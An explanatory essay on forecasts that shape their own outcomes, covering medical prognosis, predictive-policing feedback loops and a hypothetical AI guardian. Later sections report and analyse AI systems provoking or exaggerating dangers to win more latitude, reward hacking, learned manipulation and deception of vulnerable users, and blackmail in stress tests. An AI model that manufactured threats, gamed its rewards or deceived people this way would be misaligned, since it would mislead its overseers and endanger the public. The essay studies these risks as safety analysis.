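How much accuracy is lost depends on the case. In the example Miller and colleagues use for their proof, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², and the stable point is θ = 0. If ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so the error is greatest at the stable point and falls without limit as θ moves away from it. Forecasts of attacks have a limited range. In the middle town, the worst forecast's error is only 0.05 higher than the best one's.

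Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal one can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the case. For the guardian this limit is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is weak.

Miller and colleagues recommend that forecasters first estimate how the world reacts to different models and then choose the model with the lowest performative risk. This makes forecasts more accurate, but it would make the third town more dangerous, because the optimal forecast there is 1. Forecasters could use the same estimate to choose a safer model if the loss counted attacks as well as errors. Perdomo notes that the theory allows this, because a developer can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes.

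### Perfect calibration with no value

Perdomo also showed that forecasts can always be calibrated, however people react to them, provided that a forecast influences the outcome but not the information that went into the forecast. This holds even when reactions change abruptly, such as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed number. An algorithm can still find forecasts that match the outcomes overall and within a long list of subgroups. Someone who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster was very good at predicting outcomes and had no influence on them.

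Perdomo shows how little passing such tests may mean with an example in which every forecast nearly fulfils itself. If the forecast p is 0.5 or less, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and if p is higher, with probability p − 0.01. Every forecast is therefore off by 0.01, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is too low half the time and too high the other half, so the errors cancel. These forecasts pass practically every test, although their squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a coin toss. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have a squared error of only 0.01.

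Suppose the event is an attack. The calibrated guardian would see attacks in half of all months, while forecasting zero would have reduced that to one month in a hundred. Choosing the guardian with the smallest error wouldn't solve this either, because a forecast of 1 has the same error as a forecast of 0 but leads to an attack 99% of the time. Perdomo built the example to show what is possible, and few real forecasts can affect events this much. But it does prove that calibration alone can't rule out that a guardian is causing the danger it forecasts.

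### Warnings that prevent the harm

Many warnings make the danger they forecast less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that forecast which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after they go home. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, and if this works, the patients stay at home and the forecast looks wrong. Fybish and Susnjak add that when a pandemic forecast leads to measures that limit the spread, the public may decide the forecast was mistaken and trust the next one less.

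A second guardian, again with made-up numbers, gives warnings that lead people to take sensible precautions. If its forecast is p, the true chance of an attack is 0.6 − 0.5p. The guardian first forecasts 0.6, which would be the chance of an attack without a warning. People take precautions and the chance falls to 0.3, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been. The guardian retrains and forecasts 0.3, people relax, and the chance rises to 0.45. With further retraining, the forecasts swing by smaller and smaller amounts and converge on 0.4.

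If this guardian forecast 1 every month, the chance of an attack would fall to 10%, its minimum, but the guardian's average squared error would be 0.9, the highest of any forecast. The guardian in the third town also forecast 1, but the chance of an attack there was 90%, so its error was only 0.1. An overseer who compared the two by accuracy would keep the guardian that causes attacks and dismiss the one that prevents them.

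Stronger reactions to a forecast can stop retraining from settling on a stable one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event happens if the forecast is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0. A guardian in this position would warn, see a quiet month, stop warning, suffer an attack and start warning again.

A guardian can abuse the argument that its precautions prevented an attack. If it warns of an attack and none comes, it can claim that the precautions worked, but there would also be no attack if it had made up the threat. A series of warnings that nobody acted on is more informative, because if no attacks followed, precautions can't be the reason.

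### Why a track record can mislead in both directions

Doctors often judge a forecasting model by how well it separates patients who will do well from patients who won't. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed that this measure can improve because the model is harming people. In their hypothetical case, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It uses a model to forecast who will live for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they go untreated. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

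As a hypothetical example, suppose the two groups are equally large, and 70% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. The gap in survival between the groups is 20 points when the hospital treats everyone, and 40 points after it adopts the model and stops treating fast tumours. A common score for this kind of model is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. This score rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 because a fifth of the patients with fast tumours now die when treatment would have kept them alive.

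A model's performance score can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors treat the patients at highest risk and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model becomes less accurate at telling them apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

The score can still be useful to someone who knows who got the intervention before the model was introduced. If nobody used to get it and people at high risk of some harm now do, a model that separates people better after the change shows that the intervention has made the high-risk group worse off. If everybody used to get it and now only the high-risk group does, a better score means that the low-risk group is safer without it. These rules hold in a simple setting with two groups and an old policy that treated either everyone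 or no one.

Calibration can also help an overseer detect a model's effect on outcomes if they have data from before the model was in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data will stay calibrated only if the decisions it changed affected no one's outcome. In the first town, the forecast of 0.10 matched the old records but fell short of the new rate of 0.16. That gap was evidence that the patrols were causing attacks, provided nothing else in the town had changed. Retraining the model closed the gap and so removed that evidence.

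Testing a model in one place may also give developers a false impression of how it will do elsewhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from a sample, such as an app's current users, and then make forecasts for a wider population. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They also found a trade-off between changing the world with forecasts and learning about it from the resulting data.

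### Forecasts of death after cardiac arrest

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If they forecast that the patient won't recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. The death seems to confirm the forecast, and it also goes into the data that other doctors use to learn which patients can't recover.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to find out how often patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients at one American centre, 1,431 had died either after doctors withdrew life support because the outlook for the brain seemed poor, or from organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four specialists reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment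 had continued.

In 913 cases, or 64%, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. All of them did so in only 227 cases, and they all put it at 10% or more in just 18. The specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and they often disagreed with each other. Their estimates are opinions about something nobody could observe. They suggest that some of these forecasts were self-fulfilling, but they can't show how many patients would have lived.

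*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Some patients with one sign of severe brain damage, such as missing eye reflexes or very abnormal brain waves, recovered well, but none with two or more signs did.

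Forecasts based on two or more signs therefore seem reliable, even though doctors elsewhere act on them in ways that would make them come true. But with only 33 good outcomes, the study could easily have missed a false alarm rate of a few per cent. The doctors also knew the test results while treating the patients, and the study left out 39 patients whose life support ended early. Those patients' signs were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered.

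The two studies are compatible because they looked at different forecasts. Goetze and colleagues tested a strict rule on patients who had been in a coma for at least three days, while Elmer and colleagues reviewed decisions made by doctors at one centre over more than twelve years. In about a quarter of the cases where those doctors withdrew life support because of a poor outlook for the brain, they did so within 37 hours, although current guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a forecast. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because the specialists gave patients who died in the first 72 hours a lower chance of recovery than those who died later.

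## When does a rising count of threats only reflect more searching?

A forecast of danger can seem to come true because people look harder where it predicts danger. When police send extra officers to a district, the officers usually notice more crimes there, so recorded crime goes up even if people commit no more crimes than before.

Researchers have studied this detection effect closely in predictive policing, where software forecasts where crime will happen, police patrol those places, and the officers' records go into the next forecast. PredPol, one of the first American programs of this kind, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and estimates the crime rate in each box at time t as:

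rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes, of θωe^(−ω(t − s))

Here μ is the box's usual rate and s is the time of a past crime. θ sets how much extra risk each past crime adds, and ω sets how quickly that risk fades, much as aftershocks do. But *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the writer Haskins's observation that seismographs are everywhere and pick up an earthquake wherever it happens. Many crimes leave no record unless somebody calls or a police officer happens to be there to see them.

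### One officer and two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer who visits district A or district B each day. An urn holds one ball for every crime on record, labelled with the district where the crime occurred. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the district on its label. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball with the same label.

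Suppose she has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either district, and the urn starts with one ball for each. On most days she finds nothing and the urn stays the same. If the first crime she finds is in A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, and she goes to A on two days out of three. If the second is also in A, she goes there on three days out of four. The chance that the first three recorded crimes all come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. It would be 1/8 if she chose the district by tossing a fair coin every morning.

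A's share of the visits settles down over time, but chance determines where. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Starting with a longer record makes the final share less erratic but preserves any imbalance in that record. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will probably end up between 50% and 70%, and the officer will never learn that the two districts are equally safe.

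Suppose a day's patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Each visit to B adds slightly more recorded crimes on average, and those records lead to more visits to B, so B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. An officer who split the year evenly would record about 20 crimes in B and 18 in A. Once she goes to B every day, she records about 40 a year there and none in A. A reader of the log would think that crime had doubled in B and vanished from A. If the city gave B more officers because of the higher count, the count would rise again.

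B does have more crime, but sending the officer there every day finds only 11 crimes per 100 days, compared with about 10.5 if patrols matched each district's share of crime, and it leaves A with no patrols. Ensign and colleagues aim to match those shares, which here means sending the officer to B on 52.4% of days.

The mathematical result is about the very long run. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with one ball for A and one for B will hold about 2,000 balls for B by the time it holds 1,000 for A, and a single officer would take about 77 years to reach that point. A large police force would reach it much sooner, and so would a system that discards old crimes from its data.

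### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), which came before the urn model, Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. As the American Mathematical Society explains, they made an estimate of drug use independent of police records by first using census data to build a synthetic population of the city, with a realistic mix of ages, incomes, races and home locations. They then used a national health survey to estimate how likely each kind of person was to have used illegal drugs in the past year.

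Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

*To predict and serve?* simulated the feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but it doesn't measure how much more they find.

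Critics objected that many people take drugs away from home. Lum answered them in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights data organisation where the research was done. She replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors. She also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative records would become less representative once police used them to direct patrols.

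Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same Oakland data. The area with the most police records started with 609 balls, and a randomly chosen area started with 7. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area, so it should have received 61% of the patrols. In the simulation, which also removed old records at a rate of 1% a day, the first area eventually received all the patrols. The same happened when they compared it with the area that had the second-most records, where its share should have been 56.7%.

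### Why calls from the public help

Residents can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby, so if the urn also receives these reports, a district that the officer never visits still gets new balls. The table applies the formula from Ensign and colleagues to the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, assuming that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen.

| Weight given to crimes the officer finds | B's long-run share of patrols |
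|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 0% (public reports only) | 52.4%, the correct share |

Even a few crime reports from the public stop the runaway feedback. If two areas have equal crime rates, the reports also bring each area's long-run share of patrols back to exactly half. If the rates differ, some error remains unless the system ignores what officers find, and the error grows with the difference. If the system weighted public reports and officers' findings equally, the busiest area of Oakland would get about 66% of the patrols instead of 61%.

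All of this assumes that people in every district are equally willing to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that dropped this assumption. The forecasts predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime those districts had.

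### Throwing away records on purpose

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that officers find, and a larger share of them where patrols were more likely. Suppose the officer goes to A on 90% of days and the true rate is 10% in both districts. In 1,000 days she finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops each A record with a probability of 90% and each B record with a probability of 10%, which leaves about nine from each. The remaining records correctly show that the districts have equal rates, but about 82 of the 100 records are lost. Police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places, as survey statisticians do when they sample some groups more than others.

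When the data also include public reports, the correction keeps them and gives full weight to those from the district the officer did not visit. This brought patrols back to roughly the right shares in the Oakland urns. The correction also worked with PredPol's own algorithm. Over 300 simulated years, the corrected forecasts were noisy but stayed near the right share, while the uncorrected ones varied wildly from run to run.

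The correction requires a record of how likely each patrol was, and it doesn't work for a district that officers never enter. It also adjusts only for the number of visits, so if officers search more people per visit in A than in B, A will still look worse in the remaining records.

### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, studied real patrols instead of a simulation. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time during their shifts. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human crime analyst chose them on others. The days were assigned at random, and the officers were not told which method had been used.

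The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but recorded crime also roughly doubled or rose even more.

| Division | Arrests in boxes: analyst, algorithm | Crimes in boxes: analyst, algorithm | Arrests per 100 crimes: analyst, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
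| Foothill | 33, 61 | 221, 714 | 14.9, 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34, 57 | 485, 1,021 | 7.0, 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102, 208 | 993, 1,937 | 10.3, 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm led to more arrests in the boxes because it picked places with more crime. That is plausible, but only about 500 of the more than 10,000 arrests happened inside the boxes, so the evidence on race is weaker than the total suggests. Black people made up 49% of the arrests in the boxes on days when analysts chose them and 56% on days when the algorithm did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few arrests, the study could also have missed a real effect.

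The trial could not show whether the loop exists. The algorithm used only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves, so arrests did not feed back into the forecasts. The two kinds of map also alternated daily, and as Semsar and colleagues note, the trial did not measure where patrols would end up after long use. It compared the algorithm with analysts, so it would not have revealed any bias they shared. It also did not count stops and searches, even though arrests made up only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues themselves thought pessimism might be warranted if forecasts used arrests or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

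### What happens inside the boxes

*Algorithmic Policing*, a later working paper (Jabri, 2023), can separate detection from real changes in crime somewhat better. It examines a large American jurisdiction that added two types of burglary to its PredPol forecasts in November 2019. The software kept calculating the old boxes but stopped showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar boxes that they did not.

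Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, which Jabri puts at nearly 30%, with no sign that it had moved to nearby areas. Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly equal to their average level. Traffic incidents also rose, though the evidence for this is weak. Patrols probably deterred burglars and robbers while recording more traffic offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The gunfire calls are harder to interpret, because officers may have heard shots themselves or residents may have called more readily with police nearby.

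The effect of patrols on the next forecast therefore depends on which offences the forecast uses. Patrols lower the count of burglaries, so a forecast based on burglaries then sends officers elsewhere, but they raise the count of traffic offences, so a forecast based on those sends officers back. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars actually went, so the size of these effects per hour of patrol is unknown.

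More recent work has not settled how strong the loop is in practice. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still lists it as a risk of hotspot software, such as a knife-crime model used by West Midlands Police in England. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar loops when police used older hotspot maps without a predictive algorithm. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate than the older maps at first, but its bias grew faster. In some of the simulations the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the loop amplifies whatever imbalance the local records contain. Field evidence is scarce partly because the software companies have not released their raw data, according to The Markup (2021).

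### Seeing more threats as threats become rarer

A guardian's count of threats can also mislead because the guardian's idea of a threat has widened. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a 60-face scale that ran from not at all threatening to very threatening. For half the students, about 50% of the faces came from the more threatening half of the scale throughout. For the others, after the first 200 faces, that share fell in steps to 6%.

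The students who saw fewer threatening faces began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. The other students' standards did not change. In another of the seven experiments, 84 students reviewing proposals for research on people rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical ones became rarer. In experiments with blue and purple dots, the effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and also when they asked people to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five who did so best.

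The extra threats were false by the students' earlier standard, though nobody meant to invent them. A guardian that had removed most of a danger could keep reporting nearly as much of it, and so keep its freedom to act, without knowing that it had succeeded.

But observers usually become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and so miss more of them, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells. Which way they shift can depend on whether they learn after each judgement if they were right. Levari's students got no such feedback, and there was no objectively correct answer to give them. Threats in that study were also fairly common, even at 6%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in airport baggage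 checks and cancer screening contain a target. The widening seems most likely where a threat is a matter of judgement and nobody corrects false alarms.

### Telling found threats from created ones

Suppose police double their patrols in district B and recorded crime rises from 20 to 40. The increase could be a detection effect, in which police learn of crimes they would otherwise have missed, or an induced threat, in which the patrols cause more crimes, perhaps because aggressive stops lead to fights. Both can happen at once, since extra contact with the police also creates more opportunities for violence.

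A count of crimes that doesn't depend on where the police look, such as a survey asking residents what crimes they have experienced, can show whether a rise in recorded crime reflects more crime or only more searching. If residents report as much crime as before, the police are finding more of it. If residents report more, the danger has grown. Calls to the police are a weaker check, because people may call more often when a patrol car is nearby.

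Without a survey, an overseer can look at crimes found per visit. In the urn model, the officer finds 11 crimes per 100 visits to B however often she goes, so a rise in that rate would suggest that something besides the number of visits had changed. But the rate would also rise if officers searched harder on each visit, and it could fall if several officers found the same crimes.

Even a real increase could have a cause other than the extra patrols. For example, police might have sent them because a new gang had moved into B, and the gang could have caused the increase.

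## Why might an AI guardian provoke or manufacture dangers?

Some writers on AI have proposed giving a machine the job of protecting humanity, with more power than any police force has had. If it were allowed to do more when it reported more danger, its protective actions could create the threats used to justify them, as those of an army or a police force can. It might also create danger on purpose, or learn to do so in training without anyone intending it.

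### The AI Nanny and the AI police

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI system that would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to homes, factories and self-driving cars.

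Goertzel also gave the AI Nanny limits. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to stay open to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its goals. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary.

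LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, describes the delay an AI guardian would impose as lasting until a set time, until certain conditions are met, or forever. With a fixed end date, the guardian couldn't stay in power longer by pointing to new dangers. But if it had to step down only once the world was safe, it would keep its powers for as long as the world stayed dangerous.

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, explored a simpler guardian made from narrow AI, meaning programs that do particular tasks well but lack general intelligence. This "AI police" would monitor every research centre that might be able to build a superintelligence, identify people doing banned research, and look for early signs of danger. He modelled it partly on software used in New Orleans to identify potential criminals from their activity on social networks. He wanted the system to have no blind spots, but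 worried that it might fail to monitor its own centre.

Setting up the AI police would first require one state to gain power over the whole world. Turchin said this plan "is not what we recommend" and warned that it could be dangerous and immoral. He also thought that attempts to fight the resulting world government might lead to catastrophic terrorism. The AI police could then cite this induced threat as a reason for more surveillance.

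Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interests. Alignment Forum's *fai complete* applies a similar argument to an AI that is only a tool. Even a tool must decide how many resources to use and how to present its answers, and it could make catastrophic mistakes in many ways. An AI Nanny would make far more decisions, including which technologies count as threats.

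Goertzel thought the AI Nanny would be much easier to build because it would not radically rewrite itself, and keeping an AI's goals stable through such rewriting is the hardest problem. This is only a partial answer, since stable goals can still be wrong, and Goertzel admitted there is no perfect way to specify them. Turchin accepted that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the usual control problems, so he looked for one that was not superintelligent.

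### A permission rule that rewards danger

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, suggested giving an AI system a limited "budget" of impact so that it would do its job with few side effects. An overseer might reasonably give a guardian a larger budget when the danger is greater. Suppose a guardian's impact budget each month is 100 units multiplied by the probability it forecasts of a catastrophe that month.

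| What the guardian does | True monthly risk | Forecast | Impact allowed | Does the long-run record match the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 5% | 5% | 5 units | Yes |
| Exaggerates | 5% | 20% | 20 units | No |
| Provokes, then reports honestly | 20% | 20% | 20 units | Yes |

An overseer can eventually catch the exaggeration. Over 100 months, a true monthly risk of 5% would lead to about five catastrophes, while the 20% forecasts imply twenty. If the risk really were 20%, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about 1 in 50,000. But this takes time. Even at a true risk of 20%, the chance of ten months without a catastrophe is about one in nine, so a quiet first year would prove little. If the catastrophe could happen only once, there would be no useful record, and exaggerating might be easier than provoking.

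The guardian that raises the true risk to 20% gets the same 20 units as the one that exaggerates, but its forecasts are calibrated. The overseer can remove the motive to exaggerate with a large enough penalty for forecasts that don't match how often catastrophes happen, but the guardian would still have a motive to provoke them. Provoking a danger might use up some of the guardian's budget, but even if it took three of the original five units, the guardian would have 20 the next month.

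A heavy penalty on average squared error, the measure used earlier to compare forecasts, could discourage this provocation, because an honest forecast of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.0475 for an honest forecast of 5%. But an honest forecast of 95% also has an error of 0.0475, and it allows 95 units of impact, so the penalty would not discourage a guardian from making catastrophe almost certain.

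The budget would also need a good definition of impact. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had acted very passively. The definition of an induced threat relies on a similar comparison, and both are equally hard to make, partly because inaction can cause harm. For example, a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

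### Plans, habits and side effects

A guardian could come to create danger through a deliberate plan, a habit reinforced in training, or a side effect that nobody noticed.

To provoke danger deliberately, a guardian must predict that more danger will bring it more latitude, and act on that prediction. It doesn't need to hate people or enjoy power, since latitude is useful for almost any goal. Its training doesn't need to have rewarded provocation either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that an AI system might learn to make accurate predictions entirely from historical data, which it can't affect, and later face a situation where it knows it can influence the outcome. If it learned to be accurate by any means, it might start making the world more predictable, with bad effects on things like crime or healthcare. Restricting an AI system to making predictions therefore wouldn't remove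 the danger.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a hypothetical cleaning robot to illustrate how rewards could reinforce bad behavior. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it might just close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it might make messes so that it has more to clean.

The paper says the robot may make messes intentionally, but it could also start making them without a plan to earn more points. Suppose it gets a point for each mess it cleans, and the office staff make 10 messes a day. One day it accidentally knocks over a plant, sweeps up the soil, and gets an extra point. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when reward follows them, so the robot could learn to knock over plants as well as sweep up the soil. If it knocked over 20 plants a day and swept up after each one, it would earn 30 points instead of 10, but the office would be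 no cleaner. A guardian rewarded for each threat it stopped could similarly learn to create threats, without any plan to gain power.

A guardian can create a danger as a side effect, without benefiting from it. The patrols in an earlier example would have angered the town whether or not anyone rewarded the guardian for its forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, warns that a system with broad permission to use software tools can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert. A guardian that could act on its own forecasts might therefore start a confrontation because of an honest mistake.

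It matters which of these is happening because each would respond differently if the overseer stopped giving the guardian more latitude when it reported more danger. A guardian with a deliberate plan would no longer have a reason to provoke anyone once it knew about the change. A habit might continue until somebody retrained the system, and a side effect would continue regardless.

### Programs that changed their own data

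Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning programs would change their surroundings to make their own tasks easier. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a program's own behaviour changes the data it receives. It can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so reduces crashes. It is a problem when the designer wanted better predictions and the program instead makes the world easier to predict.

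A program may have an incentive to create dangers but never learn to act on it. For example, a program that predicts which articles people will click on could get a better score if the least predictable readers left. But if its training rewards only predicting the current click, it gets no reward for driving those readers away. Krueger and colleagues called such an incentive hidden and asked which training methods would reveal it.

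In one of two very simple tests, a program had to predict two random numbers each round. Both were zero on average, so the best honest prediction for each was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on one number and removes all the error on the other a round later. This lowers total error in the long run if the other number's usual variance is more than 0.25.

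The other test was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximise only its reward in the current round, so they wanted it to defect. If it mostly cooperated, it was giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, which they had tried to prevent.

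| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Passed both tests almost every time |
| Population-based training | Often failed both tests, especially with large populations and frequent selection |
| A second learning algorithm that adjusted the first, using total reward over several rounds | Failed the Prisoner's Dilemma test |
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards | Failed the Prisoner's Dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs |

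Population-based training runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each copy may optimise only for the present, but selection favours copies that have benefited from their own earlier actions. This happened even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues thought this was because a copy that cooperated in one round had probably cooperated in the round before, and so had a better score.

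The Q-learning failures show that selection isn't always necessary, because a program can also credit its current move with the benefit of its previous one. But they depended on an unusual setup, in which the program began with an artificial memory of defecting and the first round treated its previous move as cooperation. Without a setup of this kind, it always learned to defect.

### A recommender that changed its readers

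Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news website with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page made readers more interested in its topic, and readers interested in what they saw became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict what readers would click on. In 20 trials, the researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selected the most accurate of 20 networks after every ten steps.

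Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by a larger amount, and changed the mix of readers faster. In the simulation, the site usually ended up with only one type of reader.

More accurate networks might change their readers more just because they choose articles better, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did, and at low accuracy it changed them less. By design, recommendations in the simulation always changed readers, so the experiment shows only that the choice of training method can make the change bigger. The results also held only if the mix of readers was fairly even at the start and changed faster than the readers' interests did.

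The proposed remedy was context swapping, which regularly moves each program to a different copy of the environment, so that the benefit of any change a program makes to its surroundings goes to the next program placed there. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although programs in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

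Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes to readers on the simulated news site, and it made learning worse under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues thought the method was unsuitable there because the copies of the site became increasingly different, so the best recommendations on one might be wrong on another. The same problem could arise if a developer moved guardians between towns so that none benefited from dangers it had provoked, because towns differ and a newly arrived guardian might not know which dangers were normal.

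The developer in the earlier example, who tried several forecasting models in similar towns and kept the most accurate, would create the same kind of pressure as population-based training. But Krueger's programs were tiny by today's standards, had no authority to gain, and didn't deal with threats. The experiments show how an incentive can be revealed, but not how likely that is in a modern AI system.

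### What newer tests have found

The closest later test is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which used reinforcement learning to train language models to get good feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

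An auditor would struggle to find this selective behaviour. A random sample of 100 users would contain about two vulnerable ones, with a 13% chance of containing none. A guardian with a similar habit might provoke people only in the few places where it was rewarded for doing so, and look trustworthy everywhere else. But the users were simulated, and the models were rewarded with approval rather than authority.

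Bad habits may also spread between AI systems. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies programming agents that learn to exploit the way their code is tested. These strategies can spread to the agents' collaborators without an attacker introducing them. If the same were true of guardians, one that had learned to create threats so that it could respond to them could spread this habit to others.

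Some evidence also suggests that language models will choose harmful means to an end. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey study, reproduces an account of tests that the AI company Anthropic ran on 16 models from several developers. In simulated scenarios, models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. The scenarios were artificial and designed to stress the models, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

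No known experiment has shown an AI guardian manufacturing threats to gain authority. This is only weak evidence that guardians would not do it, because researchers may not have tested for it.

### Why a well-trained guardian might not do it

Goertzel argued that people are too quick to assume an AI system would behave like a human ruler. He thought the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. If developers built an AI system to pursue certain goals, he saw no reason why it would become greedy and replace those goals. He also thought the arguments that AI systems would naturally seek power apply mainly to systems that have to compete with others of similar strength, and the AI Nanny would have no such competitors.

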